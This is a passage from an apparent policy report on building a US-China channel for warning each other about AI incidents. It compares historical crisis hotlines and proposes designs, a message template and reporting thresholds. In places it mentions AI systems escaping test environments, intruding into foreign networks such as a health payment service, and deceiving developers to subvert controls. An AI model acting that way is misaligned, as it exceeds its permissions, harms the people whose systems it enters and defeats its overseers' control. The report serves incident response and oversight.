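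Announcing training runs is a weak analogy to announcing missile launches. A launch notice protects the sender by keeping the launch from being mistaken for an attack. Training runs carry no such risk, and announcing them would show a rival how fast a lab was moving. Ruhl compared the idea with an American rule that required companies to tell their own government about large training runs, but Trump revoked the order containing that rule in January 2025. The rest of the proposal does not depend on announcing training runs.

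Karson and Koh want a smaller commitment, a voluntary channel for technical facts about malfunctions, misuse, theft by third parties and loss of control. They reason that a voluntary channel gives neither side an advantage, so it is harder to use as leverage. China has sought concessions before in return for joining such arrangements, and Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk. They also want regular exchanges in quiet times and a formal, renewable agreement.

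They suggest the State Department for the American end, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State Department already runs the risk reduction centre that exchanges messages with Moscow. CAISI is the government's main point of contact with frontier labs and has agreements to test their models before release. For the Chinese end, they suggest either the foreign ministry working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI, or the Cyberspace Administration alone. The Cyberspace Administration has technical staff and is close to the top leadership, so a notice could reach people who understand it without first passing up through the political hierarchy.

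They prefer civilian agencies because they expect military ones to be more exposed to political shocks. The events of 2022 only partly support this. Beijing suspended civilian cooperation on the same day as the military talks, but the climate talks resumed much sooner than the military ones.

Godek and Elmgren put more weight on meetings. They propose a coordinating group that would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cyber security specialists and industry representatives. The governments would introduce these groups in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI that causes trouble in the physical world. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

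The MMCA meetings are an awkward model, because Beijing cancelled them in 2022 and did not resume them for 20 months. Still, regular meetings could produce the definitions that the September agreement lacks, and seats for industry would give labs someone to call. If the governments set up the channel as a separate commitment with its own staff, cancelling the meetings would not automatically close it. Neither version of the September agreement makes that separation clear.

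Another disagreement is about what to discuss first. Scholars writing for Brookings advise starting with a few narrowly defined technical risks, keeping export controls and international regulation for separate talks, and leaving red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides have built some trust. Abiri proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That subject is more ambitious because it involves each country's own regulation, and a dispute over it could delay an alert system that needs much less agreement.

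Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that California could build trust and a set of rules before the federal government did. California receives incident reports from labs, but a US state cannot easily commit the country to warning a foreign government, so at best it could provide a model.

### Hopes in China and doubts on both sides

Chinese experts have mostly given the arrangement a cautious welcome. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Neither government has yet named the emergency contacts that Xiao, of Tsinghua University,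 asked for in September.

The sceptics' best evidence is the history of other crisis lines with China. Ruhl himself noted in 2024 that China has ignored such lines during crises, so another one may achieve nothing. He argued that this makes it more important to build the habit of using them. That may be right over many years, but Washington has been trying to build the habit since 1998 and has few successes it can cite publicly.

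Each side may also doubt the other's motives. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead. Trump had dismissed talk of existential danger from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their language, but officials who believed these claims may suspect that a rival's warning about a dangerous model is meant to make them switch it off.

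It is unclear whether the governments want more than the announcement. Trump said in September that his administration was reluctant to add guardrails because it wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the summit launched the AI dialogue but left the hardest questions unresolved, including Taiwan and technology competition. After the May summit, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had also been unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

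There may also be few incident reports to send through the channel. Karson and Koh accept that neither country has a well-developed system for collecting them at home, but they would start on a bilateral line anyway because negotiating one takes time and the risks are growing. That seems the better course, as long as nobody expects the line to be enough on its own. OpenAI took weeks to find out that its model had entered the Medicare service, and nobody could have sent a warning over a hotline before then.

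### Rival forums

Beijing does not want the bilateral dialogue to become the main place for governing AI. Asked whether the dialogue would be sufficient, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

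China has also been building a forum of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China offered to host it there. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI. At the following year's conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. Those countries would be natural supporters of the organisation.

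Neither forum looks like a ready substitute for a direct line to Washington. An organisation in Shanghai could hardly be a neutral host in a dispute with China. Most frontier labs outside China are American, and the United States is unlikely to join the Shanghai organisation because Trump rejects global control of AI. Both governments already belong to the United Nations, and its directory of contacts for cyber incidents could list AI specialists too. But the Trump administration would have to accept a UN role that it has so far resisted.

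Washington could create the same problem by promoting a reporting system run by the countries with the leading labs, since Beijing could argue that it excluded most of the world. Each government would then have a forum that it trusted and the other did not, and neither forum would help a lab get a warning to the other country in a crisis.

### What a rupture would leave

The US and Chinese governments have published summaries of an understanding between their presidents, but the public evidence shows no signed text, term or notice period. On this evidence, either government could let the channel lapse during a serious rupture without breaking a formal commitment, much as the Geneva talks lapsed. The nuclear accident convention is much harder to leave because it requires a year's notice.

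Chinese officials also describe the AI talks as part of good relations. Guo called them integral to a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Suspending them during a dispute over Taiwan would therefore be a visible protest with few immediate drawbacks. Neither version of the agreement exempts the incident channel from such a suspension.

The trade mechanism might partly protect the channel. Both governments have a lot of money at stake in it, including tariff reductions worth about $60 billion discussed in Shenzhen, and trade negotiators have had reasons to keep meeting when other officials were not. A line attached to their talks could outlast a dispute about surveillance aircraft or a visit to Taiwan, but it would be more vulnerable than a line between technical agencies if the dispute were about chips or tariffs.

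The channel also depends on a few people. Bessent has led the American side in New York and in public, and the previous AI dialogue did not survive a change of president. If the two governments exchanged names, telephone numbers and a message format, and gave technical officials standing permission to use them, those officials could stay in contact after their ministers stopped meeting. This arrangement is the part of the design most likely to last, but there is no public sign that it exists.

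In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to maintain the trade truce, which was due to expire in January 2027. If the truce collapses before the channel has its own staff, the officials who decide whether to continue the AI talks will also be the ones fighting over tariffs.

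## Which channels survived, and what they had in common

Nobody can yet know whether the US-China AI channel would survive a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, but older channels have faced similar disputes. The table lists them roughly in order, from those that kept carrying messages to those that stopped. "Treaty duty" means an agreement required someone to send at least some messages.

| Channel | Who ran it | Who could send | Treaty duty | Routine traffic | Rupture | What happened |
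|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Both governments | The two leaders | For some nuclear incidents | Hourly tests | Afghanistan, 1979; Ukraine, 2022 | Stayed connected; Carter used it to protest |
| Risk reduction centres | US State Department, Russian defence ministry | Watch officers | Yes | Tests every two hours, treaty notices | Ukraine, 2022; New START suspension, 2023 | Tests went on; most treaty notices stopped |
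| US-Soviet naval meetings | The two navies | Officers and attachés | Yes | Yearly meetings | Afghanistan, 1979 | Continued |
| India-Pakistan nuclear lists | Both governments | Officials, through diplomats | Yes | One exchange a year | Fighting of May 2025 | Continued |
| Nuclear accident reports | IAEA | National contact points | Yes | Tests, voluntary reports | Bombing of Iran, 2025 | Iran reported radiation levels |
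| US-China ambassadors' talks | Both governments | Ambassadors | No | Regular meetings | No recognition, 1955–71 | Continued, with gaps |
| Dartmouth Conference | Private organisers | Invited citizens | No | Regular meetings | Afghanistan, 1979 | Continued |
| Academies' arms control talks | The two academies | Approved scientists | No | Regular meetings | Sakharov's exile, 1980 | Began during the boycott of joint seminars |
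| UN Command line, Korea | UN Command, North Korean army | Duty officers | None beyond the armistice | Two tests a day | 2013 and 2020 | North Korea cut it for five years, but left it open in 2020 |
| Syria flight-safety line | Both armed forces | Operations officers | No | Calls about flights | American strikes, 2017 | Russia announced suspensions; calls apparently continued |
| India-Pakistan generals' hotline | The two armies | Directors of military operations | For nuclear accidents, if still in force | Unclear | Fighting of May 2025 | Pakistan reportedly refused one call, then used the line to arrange a ceasefire |
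| Indus flood warnings | Indus commissioners | Either commissioner | Yes | Flood data | Treaty suspension, 2025 | India stopped, then sent thinner warnings through diplomats |
| Outbreak reports | WHO | Governments; others can tip it off | Yes | Influenza data | American withdrawal, 2025–26 | Routine data stopped; case reports continued at first |
| US-China defence telephone | Defence ministries | Ministers, senior officers | No | Little | Pelosi's visit, 2022; balloon, 2023 | Beijing ignored or refused calls |
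| US-China maritime meetings (MMCA) | Both armed forces | Officers | To meet, not to warn | Regular meetings | Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Beijing cancelled them for 20 months |
| Inter-Korean lines | Both governments | Liaison and military officers | No | Two calls a day | Quarrels from 1976 to 2023 | North Korea cut them repeatedly |
| FIRST | Association of response teams | Member teams | No | Steady sharing | Export rules, 2019; sanctions, 2022 | FIRST suspended Huawei and Russian members |
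| US-Russian laboratory work | Weapons laboratories | Scientists with approval | No | Joint projects | Crimea, 2014 | Both governments wound it down |
| US-China cybercrime hotline | Both governments | Officials | No | Little | Trade secrets dispute, 2018 | Lapsed |
| Retired officers' dialogue | Private organisers | Retired officers | No | Periodic meetings | Pandemic; Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Apparently did not meet for about three years |

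### Six explanations and their counterexamples

Regular use protects a channel from neglect, but it cannot stop a leader who wants to silence it. *Securing the Signal* (Steins 2025) presents the daily exchanges between the American and Russian risk reduction centres as a model for keeping lines familiar and in working order. The Moscow hotline, which is tested hourly, is another example. But the two Korean governments had fixed times for two calls a day, and North Korea still cut their lines repeatedly. Regular calls may even make silence a more effective protest, because the other side notices the first missed call.

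A narrow technical subject might help keep politics out of a channel, but it is neither enough to keep the channel open nor essential. Godek and Elmgren name a narrow scope as one condition for lasting US-China dialogue. Two sets of naval talks are unusually similar, since officers ran both and both dealt with encounters between ships and aircraft. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, while Beijing cancelled its meetings with the Americans over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which argues against copying the Soviet arrangement with China, gives one possible reason: Moscow and Washington shared an interest in freedom of navigation, whereas Washington and Beijing interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. If this is right, a technical subject stays out of politics only while both sides accept the rules behind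 it. The Moscow hotline has lasted more than sixty years even though leaders can write about anything over it.

The argument for a third-party host rests mainly on the IAEA, which received Iran's radiation reports while Iran was under attack. UN Command is a poor example because North Korea considers it an enemy. The best counterexample is FIRST, which belonged to neither government but still suspended members because of American export rules. A host beyond the reach of either side's sanctions would avoid that problem, but it would still depend on governments for money and access, as the WHO does for its budget and the IAEA does for entry to Iran's enrichment sites.

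On a simple count, a treaty duty to send messages is the feature most closely associated with survival. All eight channels with a full or partial duty carried something during or after the rupture, compared with about five of the other twelve. New START is the counterexample, because its required notices stopped while the line tests between the same two offices continued. Governments can also fail to meet a duty, as Moscow apparently did in 1983 when it kept quiet about its false missile alarm. The duty may also not be why these channels survived, since governments tend to accept one when they already want the other side's messages.

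Ling's Stanford dissertation, *Confidence-Building Measures* (2012), gives a more exact version of the argument from fear. Confidence-building measures are agreements meant to reduce mistrust between rivals and the risk of surprise attack or accidental war. Some last because both sides want the same thing. Others last because the two sides will deal with each other again and can punish cheating, a situation game theorists call a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ling argues that neither reason can sustain an agreement to notify a rival. Such an agreement depends on a trade-off between what a government could gain by exploiting the situation and the harm an accident would do to it.

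Launch notices fit Ling's model well, and the model may also help explain China's reluctance to give them. Freeman and McFarland cite Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argues that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. A government with those priorities has more to lose from giving notice.

India's slowness to explain the missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 is the hardest case for the idea that fear of a mistake keeps channels working, since both countries had nuclear weapons and strong reason to be afraid. For fear to have this effect, the officials who hold the facts must feel it and realise that the other side may be about to act. The explanation also becomes circular if the only evidence that a government was afraid is that it responded to the other side.

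A channel's survival seems to depend more on what cutting it would signal than on how well known it is. The Moscow hotline is probably the best-known channel in the world, but cutting it could look like preparation for war, and neither government has wanted to send that signal. A low political profile did protect the American and Chinese ambassadors' talks and the academies' closed meetings on arms control, since quiet channels are poor targets for protest. But quiet channels also have few defenders when officials lose interest, and obscurity did not save the cybercrime hotline from lapsing.

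### Messages that continued

None of the six explanations covers every row, partly because whole channels are often too broad to compare. The risk reduction centres, the WHO and the IAEA each stopped receiving some kinds of information from a government but still received others.

In each of these cases, the messages that continued gave a rival little to exploit, and a government would have gained little by withholding them. The sender usually also had standing permission and didn't have to ask a minister during the quarrel. This pattern comes from the same cases it explains, so only new ruptures could test it properly. Korea already does not fully fit, because North Korea stopped the daily calls even though they gave away nothing, presumably because it valued the protest.

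### Connected but not useful

A channel may survive because nobody sends anything difficult over it. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) says the Moscow hotline can calm or inflame a crisis, depending on the message. During the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", a use the hotline's creators had not intended.

Simon and Simon's *Emotion norm violations in small communities* examines the hotline messages between Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. They coded the messages separately and compared the results with government documents and memoirs. They found ten messages, perhaps twelve, in six exchanges, all of which Carter started. In every exchange the leaders broke at least one expectation about the hotline, such as keeping it for emergencies or looking for a joint solution. Brezhnev at first objected only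 indirectly, then began to answer in kind. Simon and Simon conclude that a two-person channel can survive repeated breaches if someone else soon replaces the offender, for instance after an election. The hotline survived, but it did little in those years to bring the leaders closer to agreement.

The Syria line had a similar problem. According to Steins, Russia came to use it for ambiguous threats, and each side began to doubt that the other's messages were sincere. The line was still open, but a true warning sent over it would have been harder to believe.

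Founders Pledge tried to measure usefulness by sorting the hotline messages of the 1967 war by purpose. It classed 85.7 per cent as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear. Those shares match 18, one and two messages out of 21, so reclassifying a single message would shift a share by about five percentage points. They also describe what the senders seem to have intended, not what effect the messages had. Founders Pledge notes that two scholars disagree about the effect of the exchange of 10 June 1967. Desmond Ball thought it might have prevented a confrontation, whereas Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment.

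A channel can also be useful even if it later closes. The American and Russian weapons laboratories stopped working together after 2014, but by then they had spent two decades making warheads and nuclear material safer.

### What systematic studies have measured

Few studies examine crisis channels systematically. Simon and Simon call the scholarship on leaders' hotlines scant and mostly descriptive or prescriptive. Their earlier article, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (2020), attributes the hotline's success to the trust that leaders associate with it. Founders Pledge objects that the article offers little evidence for its theory and seems to have chosen cases in which leaders cooperated, which would make the hotline look more effective than it is.

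A much larger sample comes from Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, in *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*. They took 125 pairs of rival states and recorded their agreements for each year from 1945 to 2006, which gave 5,959 observations. They identified 303 measures, made up of 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations. They then scored each one for expected effectiveness:

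1. A single exchange of information, such as a declaration of peaceful intentions.
2. A single promise about behaviour, such as giving up a class of weapons.
3. Regular exchanges of information, or reports after a specified event. The 1972 naval agreement is in this group.
4. Repeated limits on behaviour, with verification.
5. Joint defence or foreign policy.

The scores are based on the text of the agreements, so they do not show whether anyone sent the promised messages. The dataset also omits most of the dates on which states left agreements. Bernauer and colleagues considered this a minor problem because their limited data suggested that exits from international organisations were rare. But formal exits are a poor measure of rupture, since Beijing made the defence telephone link useless without leaving any agreement. The dataset also covers only published agreements, so it excludes North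 Korea's secret line to Seoul and the unofficial dialogues.

The scale is based on the idea that demanding promises are better evidence of peaceful intentions, since a government that did not mean them would be unlikely to accept the burden. That is a reasonable way to judge how far an agreement builds trust, but in these cases the less demanding measures tended to survive. Under New START, the demanding parts (inspections and detailed data) stopped, while simple line tests continued. Negotiators may therefore choose different messages depending on whether they want a channel to build trust or to last.

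In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) tested whether agreements help keep the peace or merely reflect how much the parties already want it. Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, to study the risk of renewed fighting after wars. After controlling for factors such as the cost of the war, the decisiveness of victory and the balance of power, Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer. Demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted. This is the best statistical evidence here that the content of an agreement matters. But it measures whether peace lasts, not whether messages get through, and a peacekeeping force does far more than an office that forwards notices.

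Researchers have been slow to test even well-known arrangements. The US Navy credits the 1972 naval agreement with having "greatly reduced friction", according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the navy was judging its own agreement. The first quantitative test of whether the agreement reduced dangerous incidents came in Ling's dissertation, 40 years after the two governments signed it. In 2023, SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* still called it unclear how well current mechanisms would deal with incidents at sea.

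### Limits of the evidence

The twenty channels are a small sample, and they are not independent. Seventeen come from four rivalries (the United States with Russia, the United States with China, India with Pakistan, and the two Koreas). Much of what happened to two channels resulted from Beijing's reaction to a single visit to Taiwan. Sorting the channels in the table also involved judgement, because UN Command's line counts as a failure in 2013 and a success in 2020.

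Secrecy makes the record incomplete. Neither Washington nor Moscow has published an official list of the times they used the hotline. Founders Pledge warns that selective declassification could bias any unofficial list in either direction. Some messages may also leave no public trace. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that secure equipment is often so old that senior leaders text each other over commercial apps from their own phones.

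The closest thing to an accident notification in the hotline's history is a doubtful precedent for an AI incident channel. On 28 December 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly used the line to tell Washington that it had launched a missile by mistake. The missile seemed to be heading for Hamburg and crashed in Finland. Founders Pledge found that the account seems to go back to a British tabloid.

Well-known successes are probably overrepresented in the record, since officials praise the Moscow hotline in memoirs and speeches. The states that set up hotlines are not typical either. Every hotline on Miller's worldwide list except the one between Greece and Turkey involves at least one nuclear-armed state. Fortna found in *Peace Time* that states usually invest more in peace building in the hardest cases. If the same is true of hotlines, pairs of states with a hotline would have more crises to begin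 with, and a raw comparison would make hotlines look less effective than they are.

Uvarov, in *The Art of Containing Escalation*, considers direct contact between Moscow and Washington the main reason the war in Ukraine did not escalate dangerously, with unspoken self-restraint also playing a part. That may be true, but the two effects are very hard to separate, because governments that want to avoid a wider war will both restrain themselves and keep talking, and nobody can rerun the crisis without the contact.

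Experimental wargames offer a partial substitute, because researchers can run the same crisis several times and change one condition. One experiment described in War on the Rocks randomly assigned 28 participants with military experience to seven teams, to see how they would respond when an opponent shot down an aircraft, but there were too few participants for statistical analysis. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players, but it tested how uncertain technology affects nuclear crises and did not test hotlines.

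Founders Pledge found no game that compared teams with and without a working line. It estimated that such a game with 100 to 200 players would cost about $25,000 to $50,000, much less than building a secure link. The results could show whether people make calmer decisions when they can exchange messages. They would be weaker evidence of whether a real government would answer, since the players would not have to explain the call to an angry public or a suspicious superior.

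## Designs for sharing AI incident information during a rupture

Until someone runs such a game, designers of AI incident channels have to rely on the record of older channels. That record supports using short messages that give a rival little to exploit and that a duty officer can send without asking a minister. Five designs could carry such messages, and they differ mainly in how much cooperation they need from the other side.

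### Five designs compared

| Design | Who sends | Who must consent | Law to change first | What fails when official contact stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line between civilian agencies | Duty officers | Both governments | Rules that get a lab's report to the duty officer and let the officer send it abroad | Authority to answer |
| Clearing house run by an international body or neutral state | Governments, or labs with permission | The host and both governments | Export and sanctions rules, to exempt messages through the host | Technical follow-up, then perhaps the host's funding or access |
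| Direct links between labs | The labs' incident teams | Both labs and, in practice, both governments | Export controls, sanctions, competition law, China's rules on software flaws | Legal permission |
| Unofficial contacts on standby | Named scientists and former officials | The contacts, their employers and an official on each side | None for a bare warning; export controls for technical detail | Permission to take the call |
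| Signed public notices | A lab or an agency | The sender, unless its own government objects | None for most content, though protection from liability would help | Confirmation that anyone has read them |

Only the line between agencies connects people who can both understand a warning and act for a state, but the governments would have to choose those people. According to Asia Society, no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models or for risk diplomacy with Beijing. In China, at least eight ministries and services have a stake in the subject, and none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI. This lack of clear responsibility would hamper negotiations more than notifications, because an office can forward a message without being in charge of the policy behind it.

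In their IAPS proposal for a voluntary line, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh suggest an American AI Risk Reduction Center with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. This is modelled on the nuclear centre, whose deputy is a serving military officer. They think China's Cyberspace Administration, which is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, should take part as a state body.

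In a rupture, Beijing could still order its officers not to reply. On the American side, a change of president may be the bigger danger, since the Geneva AI talks lapsed that way. Freeman and McFarland propose a nonpolitical coordinator for relations with China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when administrations change.

The best recent evidence for a neutral host comes from Switzerland, which has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. Two days after the American and Israeli bombing of Iran resumed in February 2026, the Swiss foreign ministry said that its channel between Washington and Tehran was still active in both directions (Farge, 2026, *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*). *Switzerland Closes Tehran Embassy as Iran War Widens* (2026) reports that Switzerland then suspended its embassy's work in Tehran but indicated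 that the channel was still open. A former Swiss ambassador wrote in Fortune (2026) that the Trump administration had also relied on a Swiss back channel to contain the crisis after it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. The ambassador had handled such messages, so the account is informed but not disinterested.

Mavris's *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* quotes the peace researcher Laurent Goetschel, who calls Switzerland "essentially a postman". Swiss diplomats deliver official messages, sometimes with an explanation, and seldom mediate. That would be enough to pass on an AI incident notification, but they could not answer an engineer's questions about it.

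An international body might have more technical staff. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency to which both the United States and China belong, already supports national computer response teams. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes extending that work to AI incidents. The Trump administration's distrust of global bodies would be an obstacle.

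Direct links between labs would be the fastest design but would need the most legal work. One model is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats with one another and with the federal government. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* lists its protections, which include an exemption from antitrust law and confidential treatment. But the law expired for six weeks in autumn 2025 and lapsed again at the end of January 2026, as CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) recounts. Congress then extended it only to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). No foreign government was involved in these lapses, so legal permission can run out even when diplomatic relations are fine. A law protecting AI warnings should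 therefore not have an expiry date.

Unofficial contacts are easy to keep on standby. Two or three scientists on each side could hold a letter from an official, renewed every year, permitting them to take calls about an incident. Without such a letter, a Chinese scientist who answers takes a personal risk, and an American one may break company rules. The contacts would mainly help their own government judge a notification it had already received.

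A sender can publish a notice without a counterpart to receive it. The notice is a short message with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. An American lab could generally do this today without an export licence. But attackers can read the notice too, and the lab has to admit its failure to customers and investors. A government may also punish the publisher, as Chinese authorities seem to have done after a Shanghai laboratory released the coronavirus genome.

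These designs fail for different reasons, so they would work better together than alone. The sender would first send the notification over the line between agencies. If nobody acknowledged it within a fixed time, the sender would pass the same text to the neutral host and then publish a version of it. Meanwhile, the standby contacts could vouch for the warning, and the labs could exchange technical details.

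### A message template

Elmgren and Koh would base the template on existing schemes for recording AI incidents, including the AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers use these schemes to describe past incidents, but a duty officer in the first hour of an incident needs much less information, perhaps the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Heading | Message number, time, and type: test, first notice, update or all-clear |
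| Source | The sender's own system, someone else's, or unknown |
| System | A general kind, such as an autonomous agent or a stolen model |
| Start | When the incident began and when the sender noticed it |
| Status | Contained, spreading or unknown |
| Reach | Countries, networks or services probably affected |
| Signs | Addresses, account names or files that the receiver can look for in its own logs |
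| Advice | Steps that are safe for the receiver to take, such as blocking an address |
| Confidence | Suspected, probable or confirmed |
| Next message | A time, even if there may be no news by then |
| Contact | An office and a technical specialist |

Where possible, officers would choose from a fixed list of entries in both languages, so they would not have to translate terms like "loss of control" during an incident. The source field lets a government report a runaway system that it has detected but does not own. This is easier than admitting to an incident of its own, and the 1971 US-Soviet accidents agreement already requires similar reports.

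The template has no fields for cause, blame or intent, though the receiver will badly want to know the intent. Gomez and colleagues considered including intent in their escalation criteria but dropped it, because responders can seldom establish it early and it does not change whether countries need to coordinate. The sender could still add a fixed sentence stating that nobody in its government ordered the activity. Richard Armitage sent a similar assurance to Moscow on 11 September 2001. The sentence would not prove the claim, but if a government used it falsely, its next notification would be much harder to believe.

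### When to send, and what to send back

The duty officer also needs a threshold for notification. In September 2026 the United States proposed notifications for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). That wording would leave an officer unsure which incidents to report.

Gomez and colleagues offer something more precise. Their framework puts each incident through eight criteria and then sorts it into one of three groups, which they call escalate, alert and discard. Three kinds of event lead to escalation at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

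- an AI system helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone steals a model's weights;
- the developer loses control of the system.

They justify acting before harm is certain when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. A runaway agent in another country's networks could meet all three conditions. By their reading, California's SB 53 has only one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls.

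A line between rivals could use a shorter rule, under which the sender would notify when it had reason to believe that an AI system had been stolen or was acting outside its operator's instructions, and that the system had entered the other country's networks or probably would. This rule would have required notification of OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare service by 12 August at the latest, when the company's security team recorded it. The email went out 29 days later.

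A threshold this low would produce some notifications about trivial events. Officers could put minor incidents and near misses into a weekly summary, which would also keep the line in regular use. Gomez and colleagues point out that aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, while no binding AI framework requires anyone to report near misses.

Existing reporting deadlines are too slow for sharing incident information during a rupture. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which allows two days for reports of serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for serious cyber security breaches. Those periods suit a regulator who wants a usable account, but a victim needs a first message within about an hour, even if half the fields are marked "unknown".

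Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only line with a way to acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A junior official could then give some reassurance without committing the government, which matters where officials wait for the top leadership before they speak. It would be better to have two acknowledgements, an automatic one to confirm delivery and one that a person sends by pressing a key after reading the message. The sender could then tell a dead link from an unread message.

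An automatic test every hour and a daily test between duty officers would keep the equipment working and the list of names current. Once a month, the officers could complete a sample notification about an imaginary incident, with "test" in the heading to avoid a scare like Europe's in 1988. A government could still stop answering, as the two Korean governments' daily calls showed, but the tests would reveal this early, so the sender could switch to the host or a public notice without waiting.

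### Permission before the emergency

An advance licence is a standing permission, granted before any incident, to send the contents of the template to named contacts abroad. An American licence would have to cover companies on the Entity List and people under sanctions, since either could be a victim. The Commerce Department's permanent exemption for security work with Huawei shows that it can write such a rule. But FIRST did not readmit Huawei, so a general exemption may not be enough to reassure cautious partners. If the licence listed each field in the template, a lab's lawyer could check a message against it in minutes.

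The Treasury would need to issue a matching licence under its sanctions rules, and every new sanctions order would have to repeat the exemption. Otherwise a new order could remove the permission during the kind of dispute it was meant for. China would have to exempt notifications from its 2021 rules on unpublished software flaws. Competition authorities on both sides could state that a completed template is not evidence of collusion.

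Labs will also want to know whether a warning they send can be used against them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A stronger rule would stop courts and regulators from using the notification itself against the sender. They could still use logs, witnesses and other evidence, and the lab would remain liable for what its system did. Each government would have to give foreign senders the same protection, and a lab with staff in the other country might still doubt that its government would honor it.

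Limits on intelligence use of the messages are harder to write. No clause will stop a government's intelligence services from reading a message about a rival's most advanced systems, and the sender could not check whether they had obeyed one. The practical safeguard is to leave out of the template anything that would harm the sender if those services read it. The governments could also agree not to recruit each other's duty officers as sources, and could keep the receiving office outside the intelligence services so that engineers would be less reluctant to contact it.

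### The non-suspension clause

Beijing cancelled or suspended eight exchanges after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and nothing the two governments have published about the AI channel protects it from the same treatment. A clause to protect it could read: "If either government suspends other talks, agreements or contacts, both will continue to send notifications, acknowledgements and tests. Doing so does not mean either government has resumed talks or changed its position."

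The second sentence may be more useful because a government that has cut off contact in protest does not want to appear to give way, and the sentence would let its duty officer acknowledge a warning while the protest continued. The two governments could also require a year's notice for withdrawal, as the nuclear accident convention does. They would also have to agree to keep the duty officers at their desks and to fund them from something other than a dialogue budget.

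A clause requiring AI incident notifications cannot force a state to communicate. Russia, for example, stopped sending the notices that New START required. But the clause would at least make ending the notifications a breach of a specific promise.

The two governments first need a text to put the clause in. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the presidents finished their September summit without a formal AI agreement. The text's scope will also matter. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the American proposal that month left out controls on chip exports. Leaving them out was sensible, because a dispute over chips is among the most likely causes of a rupture. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors, including AI-enabled cyber incidents,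 where the two governments have the least reason to disagree.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* proposes a more ambitious plan that leads to a ban on AI training above a set threshold. In an early stage, the United States and China would set up secure channels between their senior AI and cyber security officials, to reduce the risk of either side mistaking rapid AI progress for preparation to attack. The ban would be very hard to negotiate, so the channels should have their own agreement that doesn't depend on the later stages.

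### A worked example

Suppose China suspends official contact with the United States over Taiwan, though the embassies stay open. Three weeks later, an AI agent that an American lab is testing leaves its test environment and takes over servers at a Chinese company that processes hospital payments. At first, the lab does not know that anything is wrong.

The table gives Beijing time, which is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter. All times are assumed except the periods allowed for a reply and a call on the defence telephone link, which come from the 2015 annex. The left-hand column leaves out the new US-China AI channel, which still had no start date in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

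| Beijing time | Today's arrangements | Layered design |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | Hospital payments start to fail | The same |
| 12:00 | The lab works out that its agent is responsible | The same |
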